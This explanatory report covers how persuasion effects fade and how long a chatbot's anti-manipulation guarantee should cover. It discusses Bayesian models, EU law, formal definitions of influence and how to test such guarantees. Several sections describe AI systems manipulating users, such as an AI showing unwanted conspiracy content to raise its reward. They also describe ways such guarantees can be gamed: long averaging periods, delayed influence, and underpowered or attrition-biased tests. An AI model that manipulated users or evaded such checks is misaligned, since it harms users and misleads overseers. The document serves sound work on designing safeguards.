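Discounting old evidence about a fixed fact is not fully rational, because an old report about it is as informative as a new one. Discounting can still be a useful shortcut when the facts change in ways that are hard to model, or when keeping precise beliefs takes a lot of effort.

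A third possibility is that people forget evidence altogether. Suppose each reader has a 20% chance every week of forgetting the auditor's report, and that those who forget it return to 30%. After four weeks, 41% of the readers still remember the report and are at 63%, while the others are at 30%, so the average is 44%. The table compares the possibilities for a fixed fact.

| After four weeks | Read the report | Control group | Effect |
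|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect memory | 63% | 30% | 33 points |
| Discounts the whole belief | 55% | 41% | 14 points |
| Discounts only the report | 43% | 30% | 13 points |
| May lose the report | 44% | 30% | 14 points |

An ordinary survey could not separate the last three effects by their averages, but they differ in other ways. If people lose whole reports, some keep the full change and the rest keep none of it, whereas if they discount, everyone keeps part of it. A control group that drifts towards 50% would suggest that people are discounting their whole belief.

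Forgetting a message doesn't have to weaken the belief it produced. For a fixed yes-or-no question, a Bayesian needs to store only her current odds. She could forget the auditor and the figures and still put the probability at 63%, like people who keep a running evaluation of a candidate and forget the reasons for it. Her belief fades only if she also loses the stored odds, or if she rebuilds her opinion from whatever she can recall.

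Whether someone who forgets evidence is still rational depends on the standard. She may always draw the right conclusion from the evidence she still remembers. But she doesn't meet the full Bayesian standard, under which evidence only accumulates, and she would do better if she kept notes.

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius thinks that standard is too strict. In his 2003 paper *Some problems for conditionalization and reflection*, he argues that rational people can violate both Bayesian updating and Reflection. In one of his examples, which Briggs retells, monks toss a coin to decide whether a traveller reaches Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories with false memories of the mountains. She goes by the mountains, certain of her route, and forgets nothing. Yet once she arrives, she should be only 50% sure of her route, because she would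 have the same memories either way.

### How forgetting the source produces a sleeper effect

The sleeper effect requires people to remember an argument but forget the reason to distrust it. Suppose an employee of the firm that would repair the bridge claims that the tax would pay for itself, and would say so whether or not it was true. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a listener who knows the source stays at 30%. An auditor's favourable report takes a reader to 63%, as before.

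Two months later, both remember the claim but not who made it. Each now thinks the claim is equally likely to have come from an auditor or the firm. The probability of hearing such a claim if it is true is the average of 80% for an auditor and 100% for the firm, or 90%. If it is false, the probability is the average of 20% and 100%, or 60%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5, which raises a person's belief in the claim from 30% to 39%.

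| Source of the claim | Right after | After forgetting the source |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 63% | 39% |
| Firm's employee | 30% | 39% |
| No claim heard | 30% | 30% |

Belief in the discounted claim has risen by 9 points relative to the control group, which is an absolute sleeper effect. The trusted claim has lost most of its influence. In each answer, the person correctly applies Bayes' rule to the evidence they still have.

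The size of the rise depends on what people assume about a source they can't remember. If a listener thinks that nine out of ten such claims come from the firm, her belief rises only to 31% when she forgets the source. If she carelessly assumes that an unknown speaker was independent, it rises to 63%. A sleeper effect should therefore be smaller among people who know that most of what they hear on a subject comes from interested parties.

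The increase should also be temporary. Suppose 40% of the remaining memories of the source and 10% of the remaining memories of the claim disappear each week. The average effect then peaks at about 5 points after three or four weeks and falls to about 1 point after 20 weeks. The curve has the same form as the earlier formula, in which distrust removes a shrinking share of the message's effect.

Perfect memory rules this out. A Bayesian who remembers everything judges the claim together with its source, so the firm's claim adds ln(1), or zero, to her log-odds however long she waits. Her final belief also doesn't depend on whether she learns the source before or after the claim. If she mistakes the speaker for an auditor and learns the truth a day later, her belief rises to 63%, then returns to 30% and stays there. It could rise later only if she learned something new, for example that the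 firm's employee had risked her job by speaking honestly. Reminding forgetful listeners of the source should also bring them back to 30%, and Kelman and Hovland found a difference in that direction.

Differential decay, the account Pratkanis and colleagues favour, departs further from Bayes' rule, because a listener who remembers the source but no longer lets it affect her opinion is ignoring evidence she still has.

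People who forget their sources can also mistake repetition for new evidence. *Influence of Repetition through Limited Recall* (2022) analyses a person who can't reliably recall whether she has heard from a source before. A Bayesian with perfect recall counts each source's information once, so if the voter read the same auditor's report three times, she would reach 63%. If she took it for three independent reports, she would reach 96%. As the repetition continues, the belief of a person with limited recall becomes extreme, and it may do so in the wrong direction, because sources that speak more often get more influence.

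A discredited message can have a lasting effect without any failure of memory. *The rational continued influence of misinformation* models cases where one source makes a claim and another retracts it. Suppose a newspaper reports that the auditor took a bribe to support the tax, and the voter thinks this is 75% likely to be true. If a bribed auditor would always have reported favourably, the original report has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, and she should settle at 34% instead of 30%. The extra 4 points are permanent, and they are rational as long as she has some reason to doubt the newspaper. In the study, many of the 101 participants accepted assumptions like these, but very few could carry out the full calculation.

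### Does decay refute Bayesian updating?

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether voters learn like Bayesians, mostly by comparing the supporters of different parties. Gerber and Green argued that the same news should move Bayesian Democrats and Republicans in the same direction and by about the same amount, provided they were equally well informed beforehand. Democrats' and Republicans' approval of American presidents does rise and fall together, which Gerber and Green took as a sign that party loyalty distorts learning less than many scholars had thought.

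Bartels (2002), in *Beyond the Running Tally*, replied that their own model implies that partisans' ratings should converge. Suppose Democrats rate a Republican president's performance at 30 out of 100 and Republicans rate it at 70, both with a precision of 4. News with a precision of 1 then suggests a true value of 20. Democrats should fall by 2 points and Republicans by 10, so the gap should shrink from 40 points to 32. If both groups fall by the same amount, they must have read the news differently, unless it was extreme.

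Bartels tested this with 1,060 Americans who answered surveys in 1990, 1991 and 1992, as views of President George H. W. Bush's handling of the economy grew much worse. Among people who had been neutral in 1991, ratings fell by an estimated 0.38 for strong Republicans and 0.69 for strong Democrats by 1992, on a scale from −1 to +1. Gerber and Green had pointed out that such differences could arise because people with different values judge the same policy differently. But Bartels found partisan differences even on factual questions, such as whether inflation had gone up or down.

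The same reasoning applies to decay, because a persuaded group and a control group also start with different views, and shared evidence should bring them closer together. If the evidence is plentiful, a Bayesian model of a fixed fact predicts that the effect will shrink, so an effect that does not shrink is the one that needs explaining.

John Bullock went further in *Partisan Bias and the Bayesian Ideal*, arguing that learning need not create agreement among Bayesians and that disagreement between partisans is never clear evidence of bias. Learning can even create disagreement. For example, two voters both estimate the cost of the tax at £50, one with a precision of 4 and the other with a precision of 1. If a leaflet with a precision of 1 puts the cost at £100, the first voter moves to £60 and the second to £75. Bartels also acknowledges that in some Bayesian models, very surprising news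 makes people less certain because it casts doubt on what they had heard before.

Decay alone therefore can't refute Bayesian updating. It implies that at least one of these assumptions is false, but we can't tell which: the fact is fixed, no other evidence arrives, people remember everything, and they apply Bayes' rule. This flexibility is also a weakness of the Bayesian account, because someone who is free to choose how fast people think the world changes can fit almost any decay curve, so the assumed rate of change needs separate evidence.

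Some experiments are hard to explain without forgetting. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, the effect of statistics about products faded by 73% in a day. For dilution to do this, people would have had to take in 2.7 times as much information about the products overnight as they had before. If people had instead expected the products to change, the effect of stories should have faded by the same proportion, but it faded by only 32%. The difference points to memory, so people are evidently not Bayesians with perfect recall, though they may still reason sensibly from what they remember.

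The evidence from political persuasion is harder to interpret because voters hear other news between surveys, and the merits of a policy or candidate can change. Gerber and Green also point out that survey questions often measure a mixture of preferences and beliefs about facts, and Bayes' rule applies only to the beliefs.

A follow-up survey could separate some of these explanations by asking about a dated fact and a current one. Suppose a message reports that waiting times at a hospital averaged 60 days in March, when the norm is 50. In July, researchers could ask what the average was in March and what it is now. People who simply expect waiting times to return to normal should still answer 60 for March. If answers for March have also drifted towards 50, and a reminder of the message brings those answers back to 60, the cause is memory.

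## Which time horizon a manipulation guarantee should use

Suppose a developer promises that its chatbot will not manipulate people into changing their support for a local tax by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale. Conversations with the chatbot shift users' support by 10 points on average, but almost all of the shift is gone a month later. The developer has broken the promise if it covers users' views at the end of the conversation but kept it if it covers only their views a month later, so the promise needs to specify a time horizon.

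### Five ways to state the limit

In the table below, L is the limit, T is the length of the period the guarantee covers, and τ is the time when a person makes a decision. E(t) should count only prohibited influence, so the control group here had an honest conversation about the same subject.

| Bound | Condition |
|---|---|
| End of conversation | E(0) ≤ L |
| Fixed date | E(T) ≤ L |
| Peak | E(t) ≤ L at every time t from 0 to T |
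| Total | The area under E(t) from 0 to T is at most L × T |
| Decision | E(τ) ≤ L |

The area under the curve adds up the effect over time, so an effect of 3 points that lasts for ten weeks comes to 30 point-weeks. Limiting the area to L × T is the same as limiting the average effect over the period to L. If the guarantee covers influence in both directions, the conditions should use the absolute value of E(t). Otherwise, 4 points in favour of the tax for ten weeks and 4 points against it for the next ten would add up to zero.

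The same effect can satisfy one bound and violate another, as three invented effects over 26 weeks show. The fast-fading effect starts at 10 points and halves every week, and the constant effect stays at 3 points. The delayed effect, which is the sleeper effect from the earlier example, starts at zero and peaks near 7 points after five weeks. With a limit of 2 points, the total over the 26 weeks may be at most 52 point-weeks.

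| | Fast-fading | Constant | Delayed | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of conversation | 10.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2 |
| Week 26 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2 |
| Peak | 10.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 2 |
| Total, in point-weeks | 14 | 78 | 125 | 52 |
| Decision after one week | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2 |
| Decision after three weeks | 1.3 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 2 |

The delayed effect is the only one of the three that meets the end-of-conversation bound, even though it is the largest for most of the period and has the largest total. At week 26, only the fast-fading effect is within the limit. That effect is more than three times as large as the constant one right after the conversation, but its total is less than a fifth as large.

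None of the three meets the peak bound, which is the strictest. An effect that never exceeds 2 points in 26 weeks also meets the other four bounds, as long as the decision falls within those weeks. But a conversation that moved everyone by 100 points would break the peak bound and still meet the total bound if the effect halved every day, because it would add up to only 21 point-weeks.

A longer period can make the total bound easier to meet. Over five weeks, the limit is 10 point-weeks, and the fast-fading effect exceeds it with a total of 14. Over 26 weeks, the effect still totals 14, but the limit rises to 52. A developer could therefore make a strong, brief effect pass by averaging it over a long enough period. Under the peak bound, adding weeks can never turn a failure into a pass.

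Real effects can also exceed the limit at one time and meet it at another. If the AI's whole effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on expert persuaders had been manipulation, it would have been more than six times a 2-point limit at the end of the conversation and would have just met that limit at the follow-up.

### Would the horizon matter if beliefs didn't fade?

Someone who takes the Bayesian model of a fixed fact literally could object that the choice of horizon makes no difference:

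1. People keep every update in full until new evidence arrives.
2. Any new evidence is the same for people who had the conversation and for the control group, and both groups interpret it in the same way.
3. So the difference between the groups never grows after the conversation.
4. The guarantee limits the difference at the end of the conversation to 2 points.
5. So the difference never exceeds 2 points.

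Step 3 doesn't follow from the first two premises, because shared evidence can widen a difference in percentage points, as in the previous section. Suppose a chatbot's hint that a councillor took a bribe raises users' belief in the claim from 1% to 3%. If a newspaper then publishes evidence that is 30 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, belief rises to 23% in the control group and 48% among the chatbot's users, so the difference grows from 2 points to 25.

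The argument does work in log-odds. If the chatbot's message has a likelihood ratio of R, the later difference in probability can never exceed

(√R − 1)/(√R + 1),

whatever shared evidence arrives. The hint about the bribe had a likelihood ratio of about 3.1, so the difference could have reached 27 points. To keep it below 2 points for ever, R would have to be no more than about 1.08. A developer who relied on permanence would therefore need to limit the strength of the message as well as its immediate effect in points.

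Changes in people's beliefs often fade, so premise 1 is usually false. The conclusion is still true for a single conversation whose effect only shrinks, because a limit on the immediate effect also limits every later one. But it is more cautious than a guarantee about a later date needs to be. With 14% retention, as in the experiments on expert persuaders, an immediate effect of 14 points would shrink to about 2 by the follow-up. Under the permanent-update model, limiting the effect at follow-up to 2 points would mean limiting the immediate effect to 2 points as well.

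The argument is unsafe when an effect grows after the conversation ends. The delayed effect in the table, for example, is zero at the end of the conversation and passes 2 points on the fourth day. Such growth seems uncommon. The 2004 meta-analysis found no absolute sleeper effect on average, but it did find one under favourable conditions.

Over many conversations, the permanent-update model greatly overestimates the combined effect because it adds up the individual effects in full. The table shows the largest effect each weekly conversation can have if the combined effect must stay within 2 points for a year. It uses the accumulation formula and decay rates from the section on repeated influence.

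| How each effect fades | Largest allowed effect per conversation |
|---|---|
| Doesn't fade | 0.04 points |
| 70% fades quickly, 30% slowly | 0.16 points |
| Keeps 80% every week | 0.40 points |
| Keeps 11% every week | 1.78 points |

If 80% of a conversation's effect remains after each week, the permanent-update model is about ten times too strict. If the number of conversations has no limit, the most effect each one can have under that model is zero. A developer might accept a limit of zero, since nobody needs a chatbot to manipulate them, but it would be hard to show that a conversation has an effect of less than 0.04 points.

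The opposite mistake is to apply a limit of 2 points to each conversation separately. With 80% weekly retention, the combined effect of weekly conversations could reach 10 points without any single conversation breaking the guarantee. For a chatbot that people use regularly, the guarantee has to limit the combined effect of all their conversations.

### How a decision makes a brief effect last

A brief change in opinion can have a lasting result if someone acts on it before it fades. Suppose the fast-fading effect is an increase in the percentage of people who would vote for the tax. If people have the conversation the evening before the vote, about 9 percentage points of that increase remain when they vote. A month later they may have returned to their original opinions, but if the tax passed, the council can still collect it for years.

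The effect on opinion falls steadily, while the effect on the vote count is zero until people vote and then stays at whatever level it reached. Purchases and donations work the same way, although people can sometimes reverse them. If a shop accepts returns for two weeks, the fast-fading effect will have dropped from 10 points to 2.5 by the deadline, so some buyers could still change their minds and return the product, but others will keep it because returning it is too much trouble.

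The main argument for the decision bound is that it limits influence at the point when it has consequences. It would allow a conversation three weeks before an election if the effect has dropped to 1.3 points by election day, but prohibit the same conversation the day before. The bound should limit the share of people who decide differently, rather than the change in their attitudes, because attitudes can be a poor guide to actions, as in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

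Even an election doesn't have a single decision date. Suppose people have the conversation three weeks before election day, and 30% of them vote by post two weeks early. The fast-fading effect is 5 points when the postal voters decide and 1.3 points on election day. The average effect on the votes is 2.4 points, which exceeds the 2-point limit even though the election-day effect is within it.

A chatbot may also influence when a person decides. If it tells a customer that an offer ends tonight, she will decide while its influence is strongest. A guarantee that only limits its influence three weeks later would not protect her. The guarantee therefore has to bound the chatbot's peak influence over all the dates on which it could get her to decide.

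A person who comes to believe a false claim about a medicine may need that medicine next week, in ten years or never. Because nobody knows the date in advance, a guarantee can protect her decision only if it limits the claim's effect throughout the period in which she might need the medicine.

Some influence affects many small decisions. Suppose the three invented effects are changes in the percentage of people who choose a sponsored brand, and everyone shops once a week for 26 weeks, starting a week after the conversation. For every 100 people, the fast-fading effect would change about 10 purchases, the constant effect 78 and the delayed effect 126. These numbers are close to the totals in point-weeks because adding up the effect over regular decisions approximates the area under the curve. If the decisions are equally important, the decision bound becomes a total bound.

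Other harms don't involve a decision. A chatbot might convince someone that her sister despises her, and she might be miserable for months without doing anything about it. The decision bound would not limit this harm. The total bound would come closer to measuring it, since six months of misery are worse than one, but it could still allow a severe crisis that ended quickly.

Companion chatbots combine several of these problems. In each conversation, the chatbot can influence whether the user opens the app again. If she does, it has another chance to influence her. A guarantee that covers a fixed number of conversations would not account for this, because the number of conversations is partly a result of the influence.

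### What EU law says about time

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if this leads people to a decision they "would not have otherwise taken" and that decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break the ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

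The wording is closest to the decision bound, because it compares what people decide with what they would have decided without the manipulation. But it sets no date for the decision and no numerical limit on the effect. A false belief that never influences anyone's behaviour would probably not meet the conditions, however long it lasted.

The harm from a manipulated decision can come much later than the decision itself. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the ban on manipulative AI doesn't depend on when the harm occurs, as long as it is reasonably likely. One example is a well-being chatbot that encourages some users to exercise excessively without rest or water. If this could foreseeably lead to a heart attack, the ban can apply before any user has one.

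The European Commission's guidelines also give some weight to duration. Long-lasting or irreversible harm typically counts as significant, while short-term and reversible effects may count for less unless they occur often. By this standard, a fast-fading effect is more serious if a chatbot renews it every week. The guidelines also mention the cumulative effects of several actions and warn that psychological harm can build up without being obvious at first, giving the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent. This fits the idea of a total effect over time, but the guidelines contain no formula for adding up harm.

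Recital 29 in the Act's preamble also refers to "harms that may be accumulated over time" in a passage about exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Under the same recital, ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not in itself harmful manipulation.

Authorities don't need a follow-up survey to show that a company broke the ban. The guidelines draw on EU consumer law, under which a practice only has to be likely to affect an average consumer's decision to buy. The "average consumer" is a legal standard rather than a statistic, so authorities don't have to prove that a certain percentage of people chose differently. A company that had kept E(t) below 2 points for 26 weeks could use this as evidence, but it could still be fined. The average effect can be small even when a few people are seriously harmed, and the guidelines allow authorities to examine individual cases when the manipulation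 is highly personalised.

The guidelines are not binding, according to the *Prohibited practices* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. Cases haven't settled the question of duration either. The ban took effect in February 2025, and about a year later the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced enforcement action under Article 5.

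### Formal definitions of influence

Researchers have proposed much more precise definitions than the law contains. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) treat everything that affects a person's judgments, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, as a state that can change at every step. Under their definition, an AI influences a person if it makes any sequence of these states more or less likely than it would be if the AI did nothing.

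Like the peak bound, this definition covers every moment in the period, but its limit is zero. It is stricter still because it also counts effects that cancel out in the average. If an AI raised support for a tax by 10 points among half of its users and lowered it by 10 points among the other half, E(t) would be zero, but the AI would have influenced people under this definition.

Such a strict standard can stop an AI from being useful. Carroll and colleagues examined a rule under which an AI may do only things that leave the probabilities unchanged. In most of their examples, the AI's best option under this rule was to do nothing. The rule would also prohibit good tutoring, which is meant to change what pupils know and think. A manipulation guarantee can avoid this problem by covering only prohibited influence, but then someone has to decide which influence to prohibit.

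One of their examples shows why a limit at a later date isn't enough. An AI can show conspiracy content to Bob, who doesn't want to see it. Once he has seen it, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more, but he returns to his earlier views as soon as the AI stops. An AI could keep Bob in this state for a year and still meet a bound that applied only at a fixed date after the last exposure. The total and peak bounds would both count the effect during that year.

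The period a guarantee covers is different from the period over which the AI plans. Bob's first exposure lowers the AI's reward by 100 points, because he dislikes it, and each later one adds 100. The exposure therefore increases the AI's total reward only if it plans at least three steps ahead. Training the AI to consider only the next step would remove this incentive, but not the incentive to influence people in ways that are rewarded immediately. In another example, clickbait attracts users at first but later makes them lose trust, so an AI that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait and one that looks further ahead avoids it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

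They also prove that planning far ahead creates such an incentive under certain conditions. In the model, the AI can permanently change a person, and the changed person gives it a higher average reward per step. Making the change may reduce its reward at first, but that loss happens only once, while the gains continue at every later step. If the AI plans far enough ahead, the total gains exceed the loss. This theorem assumes that the influence never fades, whereas in Bob's case it ends as soon as the AI stops. The evidence on AI persuasion falls between these extremes.

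An earlier study came close to using the total bound. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated people using a system that chose which items to show them. To approximate the preferences users would have developed naturally, they simulated showing items at random. At each step, they measured how much more users valued the items they chose than those users would have with their natural preferences, then added up the differences.

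With a system trained to maximise long-term engagement, the differences added up to about 8.6. Penalising the system for shifting preferences cut this measure of preference shift to 0.7, but also reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.5 to 5.3. Positive and negative differences can cancel out in the sum, and the researchers tested the method only on simulated users. They also did not measure preferences after users stopped using the system, which a guarantee about lasting effects would need to cover.

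### Guarantees based on proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to prove that an AI system is safe instead of relying on tests alone. The approach has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the model. The model should cover all possible future effects that are relevant to the specification.

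The horizon therefore determines how much the model must predict. If the guarantee limits the effect at the end of a conversation, the model must predict how people respond to the chatbot's messages. If it limits the peak effect over 26 weeks, the model must also predict what people will forget, which news they will hear and how often they will return to the chatbot.

Errors in the model matter more over longer periods. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong in each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With a 1% chance of error per week, that minimum is 99% for one week, 77% for 26 weeks and 59% for a year. To reach 95% over 26 weeks, the weekly chance of error would have to be about 0.2% or less.

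They also suggest handling the complexity of human behaviour by including a set of possible behaviours in the model and having the verifier check that the guarantee holds for each of them. For persuasion, the set could include every decay curve that fits the data. But data from a short follow-up fit curves with very different forecasts, so the verifier could not confirm a 2-point limit at one year without more evidence about how the effect fades.

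Dalrymple and colleagues propose another way to shorten the horizon. A company could approve an AI for a limited period and shut it down unless it passes a new check at the end, so the verifier only has to consider one short period at a time. This makes sense for a machine whose dangerous actions stop when someone switches it off, but people whose minds were changed by a chatbot can keep their new beliefs after it is shut down.

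A chatbot can also pass every weekly check while its effect on users accumulates, if each check ignores what remains from earlier weeks. Each check would need to include that remaining effect. If the effect was 2 points the week before and 80% of it remains, the chatbot can add only 0.4 points without the total exceeding 2.

Nobody can yet provide this kind of proof for open-ended conversations. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves cite harmful advice from a chatbot as an example of something hard to specify, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still lists such safety guarantees as a research goal and describes the necessary world models as challenging to construct.

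### Short or long?

The best argument for a short horizon is that most effects of persuasion are largest at the start. If prohibited influence from a single conversation only fades, a limit on that influence, measured at the end of the conversation, protects people at every later date. It also protects people who decide immediately, as buyers and petition signers often do.

A short horizon also makes it clearer who is responsible. Suppose a chatbot tricks someone into supporting the tax, and over the next six months she reads honest arguments for it and finds them convincing. The trick may have led her to read them, in which case it partly caused the later difference from the control group, but her opinion now rests on good reasons. It is hard to say how much of her support a manipulation guarantee should still count. The Commission's guidelines similarly exclude harm caused by outside factors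 that a company could not reasonably foresee or control.

A guarantee needs a long horizon to cover influence that a short one would miss, such as delayed effects, harm that builds up gradually and the combined effect of many conversations. In the earlier example of weekly arguments with fast and slow decay, a guarantee that covered only the first eight weeks would miss most of the growth.

A short horizon could also encourage delayed influence. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If developers trained a chatbot to have little effect at the end of each conversation, training might favour influence that appears later. For example, the chatbot could recommend a biased website that persuades the user after the conversation ends. A fixed date far in the future has a similar weakness, because it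 allows strong influence that fades before then.

Small effects can matter if they point in the same direction. If a chatbot moves 2% of all voters from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates changes by 4 percentage points. The National Board of Trade Sweden's *Collective societal risks* calls for regulators to focus more on the cumulative, collective effects of AI on behaviour. A guarantee that covered these effects would need a limit on the effect across the whole population as well as a long horizon.

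On balance, the peak bound is the best default. It rules out strong effects even when they are brief, and it covers decisions whose date nobody knows. Its main disadvantage is that it prohibits large effects that would have faded before they did any harm. That is acceptable when the guarantee covers only manipulation, but it would be much too restrictive for persuasion in general.

The guarantee should cover the whole time people use the chatbot and some months afterwards. In the two earlier examples where the effect started at zero and grew later, it peaked after five and 14 weeks, so six months after the last conversation would have been enough for both. If people face an important decision after that, such as an election a year later, the guarantee should extend until they have made it.

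## Whether a long-horizon guarantee can be tested

The developer with the 2-point limit might survey 100 users and 100 control participants six months after the last conversation, find no significant difference in support for the tax, and announce that the chatbot has stayed within the limit. But if opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a survey this small would miss a true effect of 5 points about 70% of the time. A smaller survey would miss it even more often, which would make the test easier to pass.

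### Showing that an effect is small

This mistake is common in research too. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all relied only on a non-significant result.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the effect is small. It starts by assuming that the effect is at least as large as the limit, and the developer passes only if the data would be surprising under that assumption. No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, but a large enough experiment can rule out effects above 2 points. The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the 5% level, the developer passes if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the limits. If the guarantee covers influence in only one direction, one of the two tests is enough.

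The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues shows how this differs from an ordinary significance test. The table treats all the persuasion they measured as if it were prohibited, and converts their 95% intervals to 90% intervals.

| Effect after 5 to 10 months | 90% interval | Significantly above zero? | Shown to be within 1 point? | Within 2 points? | Within 4 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human persuaders | −0.9 to 1.7 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
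| AI | 0.7 to 3.1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The human persuaders had no detectable effect, but their true effect could still be larger than 1 point. The AI's estimated effect was 1.9 points, but the data don't rule out a true effect of 2 or more. If the true effect were exactly 1.9, confirming that it was below 2 would take about 340 times as many participants, or nearly a million people.

The developer also has to justify the limit. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* explains several ways to choose the smallest effect that matters. When researchers have no better basis, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect their study could reliably detect. That would be a bad rule for a guarantee, though it may be reasonable in exploratory psychology. With 100 people per group, the limit would be 0.41 standard deviations, or about 10 points, which is roughly the whole immediate effect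 of a conversation with GPT-4o. The developer should base the limit on how much influence would be harmful and fix it before collecting any data.

### How many people a test needs

For an ordinary comparison of two groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ²/Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation and Δ is the difference to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z₂ is 0.84. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a difference of 1 point, n is about 9,800. If only 40% of participants return for the follow-up, the researchers have to recruit 24,500 people per group, or 49,000 in total.

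In a one-sided test against an upper limit, z₁ falls to 1.645 and Δ becomes the gap between the limit and the true effect.

| Limit | True effect | Returning people per group | Recruits per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0 | 1,900 | 4,800 |
| 2 points | 1 point | 7,700 | 19,300 |
| 1 point | 0 | 7,700 | 19,300 |
| 1 point | 0.5 points | 30,900 | 77,300 |

If a chatbot's true effect is half the permitted limit, showing that it is within the limit takes a test four times as large as it would if the chatbot had no effect. A developer whose chatbot is only just within the limit will therefore struggle to prove it.

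Asking people for their opinion before the conversation can greatly reduce the number of people the test needs. Most of the 25-point spread comes from differences that existed beforehand, and researchers can adjust for them. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, the required number of people is multiplied by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, the test needs about 3,500 returning people per group instead of 9,800, and 8,800 recruits instead of 24,500. With a correlation of 0.5, it still needs 7,400 returning people per group. Opinions drift, so the correlation will usually be weaker, and the reduction smaller, after a year than after a week. Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for earlier attitudes and also averaged three questions about each policy, which reduces the random error in each rating.

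Adjusting for participants' earlier answers can decide whether a chatbot passes. In the eight-week experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, covert persuasion had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.85 points if the standard deviation is 25. With three equal groups and no adjustment, the data would rule out only effects above about 2.6 points. With adjustment, and a correlation of 0.8 between earlier and later answers, they would rule out effects above 1.9 points, so the chatbot would narrowly pass a 2-point limit.

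A peak bound is harder to test because the effect has to stay below the limit throughout the period. Suppose researchers randomly assign each participant to one of five follow-up dates, and the chatbot must pass on all five. If a harmless chatbot has an 80% chance of passing on each date, it has only a 33% chance of passing every time. For a 2-point limit, raising that to 80% would take about 17,600 returning people per group, or 44,000 recruits, before any adjustment for earlier opinions. The effect could still exceed the limit between two dates. Surveying the same people every time would require fewer recruits, but the repeated questions might change their answers.

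### People who don't come back

Random assignment makes the original groups comparable, but the people who return for a later survey may not be. Suppose a chatbot moves half of its users by 5 points and the rest not at all, for an average effect of 2.5 points. Six months later, 30% of the persuaded users and 50% of the others return. Persuaded users then make up 37.5% of the users surveyed, so the measured effect is 1.9 points and the chatbot appears to meet a 2-point limit. Overall, 40% of users return, so if 40% of the control group also returns, comparing return rates would not reveal the problem.

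Reweighting counts some of the returning people more heavily so that they stand in for similar people who stayed away. In the example, if researchers had recorded which users were persuaded right after the conversation, they could give those who returned more weight and recover the correct 2.5 points. They couldn't correct for something they hadn't measured, such as a change of mind three months later that made people avoid the survey.

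Worst-case bounds don't require such information. Researchers fill in the missing answers with the most extreme values possible, here 100 for every missing user and 0 for every missing control participant. With 60% of both groups missing, this adds 60 points to the upper bound. Even if the people who returned showed no effect, at least 98% of each group would have to return to keep the upper bound within 2 points.

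Lee bounds are a less extreme method. Researchers trim the group with the higher return rate until the rates match, removing the highest scores to get one end of the range and the lowest scores to get the other. If 42% of users and 40% of the control group returned, trimming alone would move the estimate by about 2.6 points in each direction, assuming opinions roughly follow a bell curve. The method assumes that the conversation affects people's willingness to return in only one direction. The resulting range applies only to people who would have returned from either group. When return rates are equal, the method removes nobody, so it would leave the misleading 1.9 points in the earlier example unchanged.

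Hackenburg and colleagues used several of these checks. In the original sessions, between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants left before giving their final answer, and in two of the four studies the rate differed between groups, but Lee bounds on the AI's advantage over human persuaders stayed above zero. About 69% of participants in the three attitude studies returned for the follow-up, at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or a human. The AI's advantage at that point held under reweighting and bounding.

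This is good evidence that the AI was still more persuasive than the humans, but a guarantee has to show that the AI's effect relative to the control group is below a limit. An advantage over humans doesn't show that, even if it stays above zero in every check.

The cautious assumption about people who miss a follow-up depends on whether a study aims to show that an effect lasted or that it is small. To test whether persuasion lasted, Lin and colleagues assumed that the 16% of participants who missed the follow-up had returned to their original opinions. About a quarter of the change in candidate preference remained under that assumption. The same assumption would be far too favourable to a developer who wants to show that an effect is small. The cautious assumption in that case is that missing people kept the full effect. If the immediate effect was 10 points, the 40% who returned kept 1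 point and the missing 60% kept all 10, the average effect would be 6.4 points.

### Predicting late effects from early ones

A developer who doesn't want to wait six months could try to predict the result. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines an experiment that has only short-term measurements with a second data set that has both short-term and long-term ones. Researchers use the second data set to learn how to predict the later outcome from the short-term measurements, then apply the prediction to everyone in the experiment and compare the groups. If each extra point of support after a conversation usually goes with 0.2 extra points six months later, a chatbot with an immediate effect of 8 points would have a predicted effect of 1.6 points at six months.

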